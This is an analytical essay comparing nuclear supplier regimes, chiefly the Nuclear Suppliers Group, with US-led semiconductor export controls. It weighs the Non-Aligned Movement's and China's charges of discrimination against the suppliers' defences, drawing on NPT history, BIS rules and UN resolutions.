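# Are semiconductor supplier regimes discriminatory cartels? The charge, the defence and the appeal to responsibility

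## How nuclear and chip exports are controlled

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad. States use them mainly for technology that has both civilian and military uses. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and the chips that train a commercial AI model can also run military software. Few states produce either technology, so the producers can decide, together or alone, who else gets it. When they coordinate their controls, formally or informally, they form a supplier regime.

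The best-known supplier regime is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which 48 governments agree on guidelines for nuclear exports. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states that negotiates as a bloc on nuclear matters, has long objected that the NSG is a cartel that denies technology to the movement's members. China makes a similar charge against the controls that the United States and a few partners place on advanced chips. The suppliers reply that they are keeping dangerous technology from those who would misuse it and are not restricting civilian trade. Much of the dispute is about who writes the rules, who grants the licences, and what the buyers agreed to beforehand, and the nuclear and chip systems differ on all three.

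### The treaty and the trigger list

Nuclear export controls grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its parties fall into two classes. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom are nuclear-weapon states, which commit to pursue disarmament. All the others agree never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty also promises them access to nuclear energy for peaceful uses, on terms that the parties still dispute. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page of the UN disarmament office, reports that 191 states have joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

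The treaty relies on safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so a supplier that read the phrase strictly could lose business to one that read it loosely.

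Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on how to interpret their treaty obligations. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted to meet these obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". In 1972 they agreed two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. Exports of listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state would carry three conditions: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to another such state unless it also accepted safeguards. Diplomats call the memoranda the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The committee decides by consensus. Its decisions are not legally binding, but each member declares that it will apply them through its own legislation. The committee now has 39 members.

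### The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that drew on Canadian and American technology. This included a Canadian research reactor supplied without safeguards because Canada and India had agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. The trigger list could not have closed this gap because it was an interpretation of a treaty that neither India nor France, one of the main exporters, had signed.

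*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to trace what the United States did next. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, discussed a meeting of suppliers with his planning staff that July, and the United States invited six other countries: the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan. Their meetings in London began in 1975, which the NSG uses as its founding date, though some histories use 1974. In November 1975 the seven discussed extending participation to developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. They did bring in more industrial states from both sides of the Cold War. In February 1978 the IAEA published the guidelines of the group, which by then included fifteen governments.

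Under those guidelines, suppliers were to ask buyers for an assurance that they would not use the goods in nuclear explosions, for physical protection of the material, and for limits on passing it on. Suppliers were also to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which yields the material for bombs. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to make full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities and not only the imported item, a condition of supply, but France refused. Stewart blames the French refusal, along with shifting American priorities, for the group's failure to meet between 1978 and 1991. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods (industrial items that also serve a weapons programme), but it had no forum in which to raise the matter and needed several years to arrange ad hoc controls with other suppliers.

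Iraq brought the group back. It was a party to the NPT, and it had used dual-use imports that no guideline covered to work secretly towards a bomb. When the participants met in Warsaw in 1992, they made three changes which still define the regime:

- They adopted a second control list, for dual-use equipment, material and technology such as machine tools and lasers.
- They made full-scope safeguards a condition for any new supply of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state.
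- They agreed to notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export.

Parties to the NPT already had to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, so the second change most affected states outside the treaty. In 2008 the group made an exception to this change for India.

### How the group works today

The NSG has no treaty, no secretariat and no budget of its own. Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. The participants themselves wrote the fullest account of its procedure, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). A plenary meets once a year and decides everything by consensus, so any one of the 48 members can block a change to the guidelines, an addition to a list or the admission of a new member. A Consultative Group prepares proposals between plenaries, and a Technical Experts Group advises it on the lists. The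 meetings are confidential, but the IAEA publishes the guidelines and both control lists, and any state may adopt them without joining. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, count six states that have formally declared they will, among them India, Pakistan and Israel.

A government that wants to join should be able to supply listed items or provide transit for them, run an effective export control system, and belong to and comply with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. China meets these tests and is a participant, though Maletta and colleagues find that it has lately sided with the Non-Aligned critics more than any other member has.

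Participating governments, not the group, license exports. Suppose a Swedish firm applies to sell a precision machine tool and the Swedish government refuses because it suspects the buyer of building centrifuges. Sweden notifies the other participants. If the buyer then turns to a South Korean manufacturer, the South Korean government has undertaken to consult Sweden before approving the sale, though it may still approve it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this a "no undercut" policy and explains it as a way for the other participants to refuse as well. That is the usual aim, but the participants' own wording commits them only to consult.

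Two later additions gave the licensing governments more room for judgement. Under a rule added in 1994, a supplier should authorise a transfer only if it is satisfied that the transfer will not contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. In 2004 the NSG adopted a "catch-all", under which governments control even unlisted items when the buyer may intend them for a weapons programme. A buyer can therefore meet every published condition and still be refused, and the NSG has no body to hear an appeal.

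### Where the chokepoints in the chip chain lie

Chips have no equivalent of the NPT. Control over them depends on how the industry divides up the work. An advanced AI chip passes through several chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can stop others from obtaining the product.

Engineers first lay out a chip's billions of switches with specialised design software, most of it American. A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers by lithography, which projects the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that produce it. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment in a chip factory. Foundries, the most important of which is TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture chips to other companies' designs. An AI processor also needs stacks of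 very fast memory beside it, known as high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank, adds Germany to the states that control key chokepoints. It also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. No government controls every chokepoint. The United States is strong in design and some of the machinery, but it does not make the lithography machines or most of the finished chips, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would leave China free to buy from other countries.

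### How Washington stops a sale between two foreign firms

The United States bases its jurisdiction over chip exports on the technology rather than the place of sale. It relies mainly on two instruments, both run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send goods subject to US export law without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or are made with equipment that is itself such a product.

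Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. No American firm signs the contract, and the chip will never enter the United States. BIS can still control the sale by putting the Chinese company on the Entity List, with a marking that connects the listing to the foreign direct product rule. It did this in October 2023 to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Like practically every advanced foundry, the Taiwanese one uses American design software and machines, so the chip falls under US law. The foundry therefore needs a licence from BIS before it ships the chip, which BIS can refuse.

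If the foundry ships anyway, BIS can put it on the Entity List, and it would then need a licence for the American software, machines and spare parts it cannot run without. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the large chip firms obey the rule because they would lose too much by defying it, not because any international obligation binds them. That seems to be why the rule works. It also means that the rule's reach depends on how hard American tools are to replace, and shrinks with every foreign firm that learns to do without them.

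In December 2024 BIS extended the rule further, to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of American-origin chips, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS concludes that "effectively all chips on earth" now qualify. Since October 2022 BIS has also required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they handle no American goods. It set the threshold for "advanced" at logic chips of 16 nanometres or below (a label for the generation of the manufacturing process; smaller is newer), with separate limits for memory, and has revised the definition twice.

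### Why only a few states agree on chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a forum for agreeing such controls more widely. Its members keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

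Every addition to the lists needs consensus. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even when nobody objects, and Russia has objected since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, records that Russia vetoed several additions that year, and that a growing number of states and the European Union adopted the blocked controls on their own. Members did update entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But they have not agreed on controls for the technologies that matter most to the chip dispute.

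WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition that would exclude Russia. Excluding Russia would not solve every problem, because Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, and the American chip controls apply to China by name.

Washington acted alone in October 2022 and then looked for partners because, as one official told Reuters, the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" without them. It reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. In 2023 the Dutch government introduced licences for chipmaking equipment that it had not controlled before, and Japan announced the same for 23 types of equipment. Both used their own national laws, and neither has anything like the foreign direct product rule. CSIS finds that no ally except Taiwan,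 and Taiwan only in part, has controls on advanced chips that cover China as a whole. The coalition is still thin on the American side's own account. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still urging Washington to rally its partners in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. China has copied some of the American instruments, including the Entity List in 2024.

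The main American chip rules, all from BIS, are these:

- 7 October 2022: licences for advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and American support for advanced chip production in China.
- October 2023: *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers more chips and machines, after Nvidia had sold China slightly weaker chips that escaped the 2022 limits.
- 2 December 2024: *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and a companion rule restrict high-bandwidth memory and add 140 companies to the Entity List.
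- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS never enforced.
- 16 January 2025: *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the checks that foundries and chip packagers must make on their customers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces presumed refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China.
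- 16 November 2026: *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts Chinese firms' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A regime with a treaty and a regime without one

Neither the NSG nor the group of states that restrict chips is a treaty body. The NSG's guidelines are voluntary, its members chose one another, and some of its conditions go beyond Article III.2 of the NPT. But its work is tied to that treaty, which nearly every state has joined. Under the NPT, buyers gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while sellers took on a duty to control their exports. Both sides can cite the treaty's text when they disagree. In 1995 the NPT's parties, including both suppliers and buyers, endorsed the condition of full-scope safeguards that the NSG had adopted in 1992.

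For advanced chips, by contrast, no state has promised to forgo any use in return for access, and no agency inspects data centres to confirm that their work is civilian. A country that wants to show it deserves a licence has no agreed test to pass and must instead satisfy the US Commerce Department, under rules that Washington has changed every year since 2022.

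## The Non-Aligned Movement's case against the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The parties to the NPT hold a review conference every five years and preparatory meetings in between. The Non-Aligned parties, the largest bloc at these meetings, use them to complain about export controls. The Non-Aligned Movement's working paper *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019) sets out the case at length. The Movement submitted papers under the same title in 2024 (NPT/CONF.2026/PC.II/WP.25) and 2025.

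The Non-Aligned Movement bases its case on a promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, its members had their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" recognised in Article IV. The movement has in mind electricity, cancer therapy, water management and research reactors, and it argues that restrictions widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

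The Non-Aligned parties want every new supply of nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state to depend on full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They object to further conditions set by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which most of them cannot join. Their case consists of four claims.

### 1. The sellers wrote the rules without the buyers

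A state that joins the NPT consents to the safeguards condition in Article III.2, but not to the NSG's 1978 guidelines or anything the group has added since. The NSG's founders made no decision on bringing in customer countries. Members should be able to supply or tranship listed goods, so a country that only buys them still has no obvious way to join, however good its record.

Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement at the 2026 Review Conference, complained of "undue restrictions, including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). The alternative in the 2019 paper is arrangements that are "transparent and open to participation by all States".

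Suppliers reply that every government may decide what its own firms export. Australia made this argument in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' views. It called export regulation a basic sovereign right, which a state may also exercise "in collaboration with other States". This seems a good answer for a single supplier, since a buyer refused by one country can try another. But the Non-Aligned Movement objects to the collaboration. NSG members notify one another of dual-use refusals, so the other members already know about a refusal when the buyer approaches them.

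### 2. The sellers added conditions that the treaty does not contain

For the Non-Aligned parties, full-scope safeguards (also called comprehensive safeguards) are all that the treaty requires of a buyer that has renounced nuclear weapons. They point out in their 2019 paper that no transfer for peaceful purposes is prohibited by the treaty on the grounds of the technology's "sensitivity". On this reading, the treaty provides no basis for the NSG's call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, or for the 1994 rule that lets a supplier refuse a buyer that has met every treaty obligation. The suppliers' own account of Article III.2 lends this reading some support. In its paper for the 2026 conference, the Zangger Committee describes the paragraph's "main significance" as a bar on unsafeguarded exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. That would not require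 suppliers to refuse a party whose plants are already under inspection.

The sharpest dispute concerns the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that a state can conclude with the IAEA on top of its safeguards agreement. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors discovered secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea. Ordinary safeguards deal mainly with the material a state declares. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for material the state has not declared. Maletta and colleagues count 182 states with comprehensive safeguards at the end of 2024, of which 142 also had an additional protocol in force and 40 did not.

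Some suppliers want to make the additional protocol a condition of trade. The main advocates are the Vienna Group of Ten, which has eleven members despite its name, including Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden. The group argued in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) and an earlier paper that new nuclear supply to non-nuclear-weapon states should require both full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol. The NSG has not gone that far. Since 2011 it has asked for the protocol only when a buyer wants enrichment or reprocessing technology, and even then its guidelines allow a regional inspection arrangement for the time being.

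In *Safeguards* (2025), the Non-Aligned Movement insists on "a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures" and rejects any attempt to turn voluntary measures into obligations. The paper never mentions the Additional Protocol by name, perhaps because so many of the bloc's members have signed one. Indonesia, for example, has had a protocol in force since 1999. The bloc opposes making the protocol a condition of access. In a companion *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered to the committee on non-proliferation, it called comprehensive safeguards "the universal standard for verification" and argued that any restriction on a party that has accepted them is inconsistent with the treaty.

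Individual governments have gone further than the bloc. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) covers the last day of that year's preparatory session, when delegates went through the chair's draft summary:

- Egypt wanted the chair to attribute a passage welcoming the spread of additional protocols to "some States parties" only. It also suggested repeating language from 2010 under which, as the record renders it, comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally only after the elimination of nuclear weapons.
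- Iraq, speaking for the Arab Group, to which Egypt and Saudi Arabia belong, supported universal comprehensive safeguards but described the protocol as voluntary. The group also asked that the IAEA's technical cooperation carry no restrictions contrary to the agency's mandate.
- Brazil would accept no wording on safeguards agreements and the protocol except what all parties had agreed in 2010 or what the IAEA's General Conference had adopted. It objected that the new text served the priorities of a small number of states.

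The Non-Aligned Movement has the stronger legal argument, since nothing in the NPT obliges a state to conclude an additional protocol, but its factual argument is weaker. Its *Verification* (2025) maintains that inspections under Article III give suppliers "credible assurances" and that suppliers should therefore stop restricting transfers to states that accept those inspections. Iraq had accepted them too, and still worked secretly towards a bomb. Without an additional protocol, the IAEA cannot confirm that a state has no undeclared material, so a supplier that asks for one is responding to a real gap in verification.

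The bloc also expects new conditions. In May 2026 Indonesia said the spread of small modular reactors, factory-built plants that several countries hope to export, should not create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that disadvantage developing countries. It repeated an older warning that suppliers must not use nuclear safety and security as a pretext for refusing technology.

### 3. The nuclear powers demanded restraint and did not disarm

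At the 2024 session, Indonesia listed the bloc's concerns, putting the lack of progress on disarmament first and restrictions on exports sixth. It said disarmament remained the movement's highest priority. The complaint about export controls is thus part of a larger complaint that the five nuclear-weapon states failed to deliver the disarmament they undertook to pursue, while suppliers kept raising the requirements for everyone else.

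The inspections are unequal in the same way, since non-nuclear-weapon states must open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states need not. The Non-Aligned parties want the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards as well, partly to give inspectors baseline data for measuring disarmament. Egypt found the imbalance even in the drafting of the 2024 summary. The revision changed the attribution of several demands for disarmament to "some States parties", but left the passages on non-proliferation attributed to "States parties".

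Brazil has connected disarmament to export conditions most directly. According to Maletta and colleagues, it has argued that an additional protocol is an unnecessary burden on non-nuclear-weapon states, particularly while the nuclear powers do too little to disarm. This is a strong point about fairness in bargaining, because a state that has kept its side of an agreement can reasonably ask what it will receive before it takes on more obligations.

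The complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states' arsenals is less convincing as an argument against existing controls, because it is aimed at only five governments. The NSG's other 43 members have no nuclear weapons of their own and are subject to full-scope safeguards. They cannot disarm on behalf of the United States or Russia. A country that fears its neighbour's enrichment plant would also be no safer if suppliers relaxed their rules in protest at the five states' arsenals.

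### 4. All states should negotiate the controls

The bloc proposes to replace supplier regimes with "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". Maletta and colleagues quote the phrase from the 2024 paper, WP.25, which repeats the wording of 2019. Under the proposal, all states could take part in making the rules, which would not restrict goods that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. Only the IAEA would judge whether a party was complying with its safeguards obligations. The bloc also asks for preferential treatment of non-nuclear-weapon parties, especially developing countries, so "non-discriminatory" does not mean identical treatment here.

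In one respect the proposal is stricter than the NSG's rules. The Non-Aligned parties demand a complete ban, "without exception", on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty that have not accepted full-scope safeguards, whereas the NSG made an exception for India in 2008. Egypt pressed the same point in 2024, insisting that any supply arrangement come with comprehensive safeguards and a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

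The NSG's condition of full-scope safeguards is also a precedent. The parties to the NPT endorsed it in 1995, and the Non-Aligned parties now cite that decision as their own standard and accuse suppliers of breaking it. So they will accept a condition that goes beyond the treaty's text, even one that suppliers thought of first, if all the parties have agreed to it. The objection that suppliers set controls without the other parties' agreement is probably the best version of their case, because they can make it without showing that any particular control is unnecessary.

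But "all states" includes those that suppliers suspect. In its 2022 submission, Australia argued that members of supplier regimes would share less sensitive information if they had to open their discussions to everyone, including governments seeking such weapons. Licensing officers would then know less and refuse more sales. Australia gave no evidence for this prediction, but it is plausible.

### What the 2026 Review Conference agreed

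A universal agreement also needs a forum where states can reach consensus. In May 2026, Indonesia called on the NPT Review Conference in New York to "reject any restrictions" on the exchange of equipment, material and information required for peaceful uses. The conference adopted no substantive decision on this or any other subject. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of an outcome document without reaching consensus, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes him calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

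Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to the conflict over Iran, so export controls do not seem to have caused it. Delegations could not agree on a paragraph saying that Iran had failed to comply with its treaty obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. When Viet asked for a purely procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

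The parties therefore still have only the older agreed texts to argue over, chiefly those of 1995 and 2010. The failure also weakens the case for the bloc's proposal. Iran used the consensus rule to block even a modest reform. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had nominated it for one of the conference's vice-presidencies over American objections. If a body wrote export rules by the same principle, every suspected state would have a veto over them, whereas the NSG gives that veto only to members that have chosen one another.

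### "Cartel", "London Club" and "nuclear apartheid"

The Non-Aligned Movement does not use the word "cartel" or name the NSG in its 2019 paper, its 2025 papers on safeguards and verification, or its two statements of 4 May 2026. Maletta and colleagues report that many non-nuclear-weapon states question the group's legitimacy as a "cartel", but they take the word, which critics use for the NSG, from a 2017 article by Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment.

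The older label, "London Club", dates from the 1970s, when the suppliers met in London. It conveys the critics' original grievance, which was that the suppliers met in secret and did not invite them. The accusation that the suppliers also fixed terms for their own profit, as a cartel in the economist's sense would, needs separate evidence.

"Nuclear apartheid" is an accusation against the NPT more than against the suppliers. Its best-known use is in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an article Jaswant Singh published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons. Singh was an adviser to India's prime minister and soon afterwards became foreign minister. He attacked a world order in which five states could legitimately keep such weapons and the rest could not. India had refused to join the NPT. The Non-Aligned states that did join accepted this division on the understanding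 that disarmament would end it.

### India's change from critic to applicant

India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, and for decades its governments denounced supplier regimes as a means of denying technology. Then in 2016 India applied to join the NSG. By early 2018 it had joined the three other main supplier regimes: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials.

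India is asking for a seat in the group, not for a universal agreement to replace it, which is good evidence that India's own objection was mostly to being excluded. But the older argument has not disappeared. In an issue brief for a defence research institute in New Delhi, Pandey (2026) still calls the treaty's division of states into nuclear haves and have-nots "flawed".

India's change of course is harder to use against the rest of the movement. India is not a party to the NPT and had no part in the working papers of the Non-Aligned parties. Those papers demand that suppliers cut off states in exactly India's position. Egypt and Indonesia, which wanted suppliers to refuse India, are no less sincere because India has since asked to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

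Objecting to exclusion is also no weaker a charge than objecting to supplier control itself. Anyone who argues that control arrangements should be open to all states can consistently apply to join one. India's application does undermine the more radical claim that control by suppliers is illegitimate whoever takes part, but the Non-Aligned parties' papers do not make that claim. The application also points to a practical weakness in their strategy. A critic with enough technology and diplomatic influence may do better by seeking membership than by holding out for a universal agreement. Once admitted, it could veto later applicants, which in India's case would include Pakistan. The critics left outside would increasingly be states that only buy, which have the least bargaining power.

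### The critics inside the group

South Africa, Brazil and Argentina are members of the NSG. South Africa also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil and Argentina are observers. None of them seems to see a contradiction between the two roles. Maletta and colleagues find that South Africa consistently stresses the balance between the treaty's aims. Argentina and Brazil used their recent terms chairing the NSG to draw attention to how controls might harm states' "technological and industrial development".

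South Africa co-sponsored two very different papers for the 2024 session, according to *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. One is the Zangger Committee's paper on export procedures, which Argentina also signed. The other, which Brazil and Egypt signed, blames the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm for unprecedented nuclear risk. South Africa evidently thinks it can administer export controls and still hold the nuclear powers to their promise to disarm.

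Although Brazil is a member, it has also defended its own access to technology. In 2024 it attacked a passage in the chair's draft that questioned transfers of material and technology for naval nuclear propulsion to non-nuclear-weapon states. Brazil, which is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, argued that the passage contradicted the right to peaceful uses. It also holds that suppliers should not make technical cooperation conditional on safety and security measures.

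The clearest benefit of NSG membership came in 2011, when the group tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing. Argentina and Brazil, both members, had no additional protocol, but they had a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which inspects both countries' plants together with the IAEA. The new guideline needed every member's agreement, and the final text accepts a regional arrangement like theirs in place of the protocol until a state concludes one. Egypt also objects to making the protocol an obligation, but it had no vote on the guideline and has no regional inspectorate.

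## China's case against chip export controls, and who votes for it

China takes its complaint about chip controls to the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly adopted the resolutions China proposed in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026, each titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". These are only recommendations, so no supplier has to change its licensing because of them, but China treats the votes as a verdict on export controls. It borrows much of its wording from the Non-Aligned Movement's papers on nuclear trade.

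### How China gets from nuclear treaties to chips

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the argument most fully in *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (April 2022). By then, China was already complaining that unnamed "certain countries" were rewriting their export rules to cut it off from semiconductors. Washington's first broad rule on advanced chips came six months later, so the campaign did not begin as a reply to that rule.

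The ministry starts from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As Maletta and colleagues point out, all three recognise a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, material and information for peaceful purposes. The ministry derives from them the general principle that states must prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and that every country has an inalienable right to use science and technology peacefully. It applies this principle to semiconductors and artificial intelligence, alongside nuclear energy, aerospace and biomedicine.

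This is the weakest step, because chips have no counterpart to the bargain behind the nuclear treaty.

China also disputes the suppliers' motives. In the 2022 paper, the ministry accuses certain countries of using non-proliferation, national security and human rights as pretexts in a contest between political systems. It lists the methods it objects to:

- refusing unlisted goods under "catch-all" rules without regard to legitimate civilian uses
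- blacklists of foreign companies
- "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for laws that reach beyond a country's borders, as the American foreign direct product rule does
- visa refusals and background checks that keep researchers from meeting
- attempts to turn the existing supplier regimes into a new CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee.

The ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the charge in November 2026, after Washington extended its chip licensing to five more countries. He said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry*, 2026).

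There is some evidence for this. Washington justifies the controls by the risk that China's military will benefit from civilian technology, but Maletta and colleagues note that American officials have also described export controls and subsidies as ways to stay ahead in key technologies. A government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to restrict sales even where no weapon is involved. The military reason may still be sincere. A lead in AI chips has military value too, so refusing a licence can serve both aims, and statements about staying ahead don't show which motive led to a given rule.

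The ministry's third claim is that members of supplier regimes should not set controls alone, because controls affect importers and users as well as exporters. It wants the General Assembly to discuss the controls.

China quotes the regimes' principles in its support without rejecting the regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group holds that nobody should unjustly hinder nuclear trade. The Wassenaar Arrangement undertakes not to target any state or group of states and not to impede genuine civilian transactions. Appealing to these principles is probably the best part of China's case because China does not have to claim a new right. The Netherlands and Japan both belong to Wassenaar, and both restricted chipmaking equipment after Washington asked them to join controls aimed at China. They would answer, correctly, that they acted under national law, outside the arrangement, but that does not make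 the controls any less selective.

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) answers a further objection, which it attributes to "a certain country", evidently the United States. The objection is that export controls apply to less than one percent of global trade and that governments refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that the one percent consists of the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up, and that most refused applications come from developing countries. The first reply is sound, since a product's share of trade is a poor guide to its importance. The ministry gives no figures to support the second.

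### What the resolutions say about restrictions

China's delegation began with a text that the Non-Aligned states could hardly oppose. The 2021 resolution repeats nearly word for word the movement's demands for universal agreements on proliferation and for control arrangements open to every state. *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces the resolution in full. Its 27 sponsors included China, Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and 13 African countries.

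The main changes since then are these:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue restrictions on exports to developing countries | "persist" | "persist" | are "increasing", and include "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" |
| What control arrangements should be | "transparent and open to participation by all States" | the same | "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
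| What should happen next | the Secretary-General collects governments' views | states continue their dialogue and explore "possible ways forward" | states continue their dialogue, "formulating guiding principles as appropriate" |

China was gradually turning a treaty entitlement with conditions into a general right, as small changes of wording in 2022 show. The 2021 text recognised the inalienable right to exchange technology "in accordance with relevant international obligations". The version that the United Nations published in December 2022 omits those words from the paragraph on the right, though a similar phrase survives in a paragraph on scientific exchanges. The 2022 text also warns against abuse of "the right to peaceful uses", whereas the 2021 text warned against misuse of "the goals of peaceful utilization".

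In a 2024 working paper, the ministry gave the right to peaceful use a new basis, describing it as a requirement of every state's right to development and denying that it is merely "a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations". This basis suits chips much better than a bargain about weapons, because a poor country qualifies by needing the technology. But China also gives up a more specific claim. The Non-Aligned parties can tell nuclear suppliers that they accepted non-proliferation obligations in return for access and have not received it, whereas a right to development gives a supplier much less guidance on which buyer may have what.

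The complaint about restrictions also became sharper in 2024. According to Maletta and colleagues, that year's resolution describes non-proliferation arrangements as vehicles for the new restrictions. China's working paper traces the stronger language to documents from two summits, of the Group of 77 and China (the developing countries' negotiating bloc on economic matters) in September 2023 and of the Non-Aligned Movement in January 2024. Many governments at the Assembly would therefore have been voting on words their own leaders had recently endorsed.

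The foreign ministry's summary suggests that the 2026 text is similar to earlier resolutions. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, passed the draft on 31 October, Beijing time. According to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report on the ministry's briefing by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the resolution calls for a stronger UN role and protection of developing countries' lawful right to use technology peacefully. It also urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations, which is almost the same request as in the first numbered paragraph of the 2021 and 2022 resolutions.

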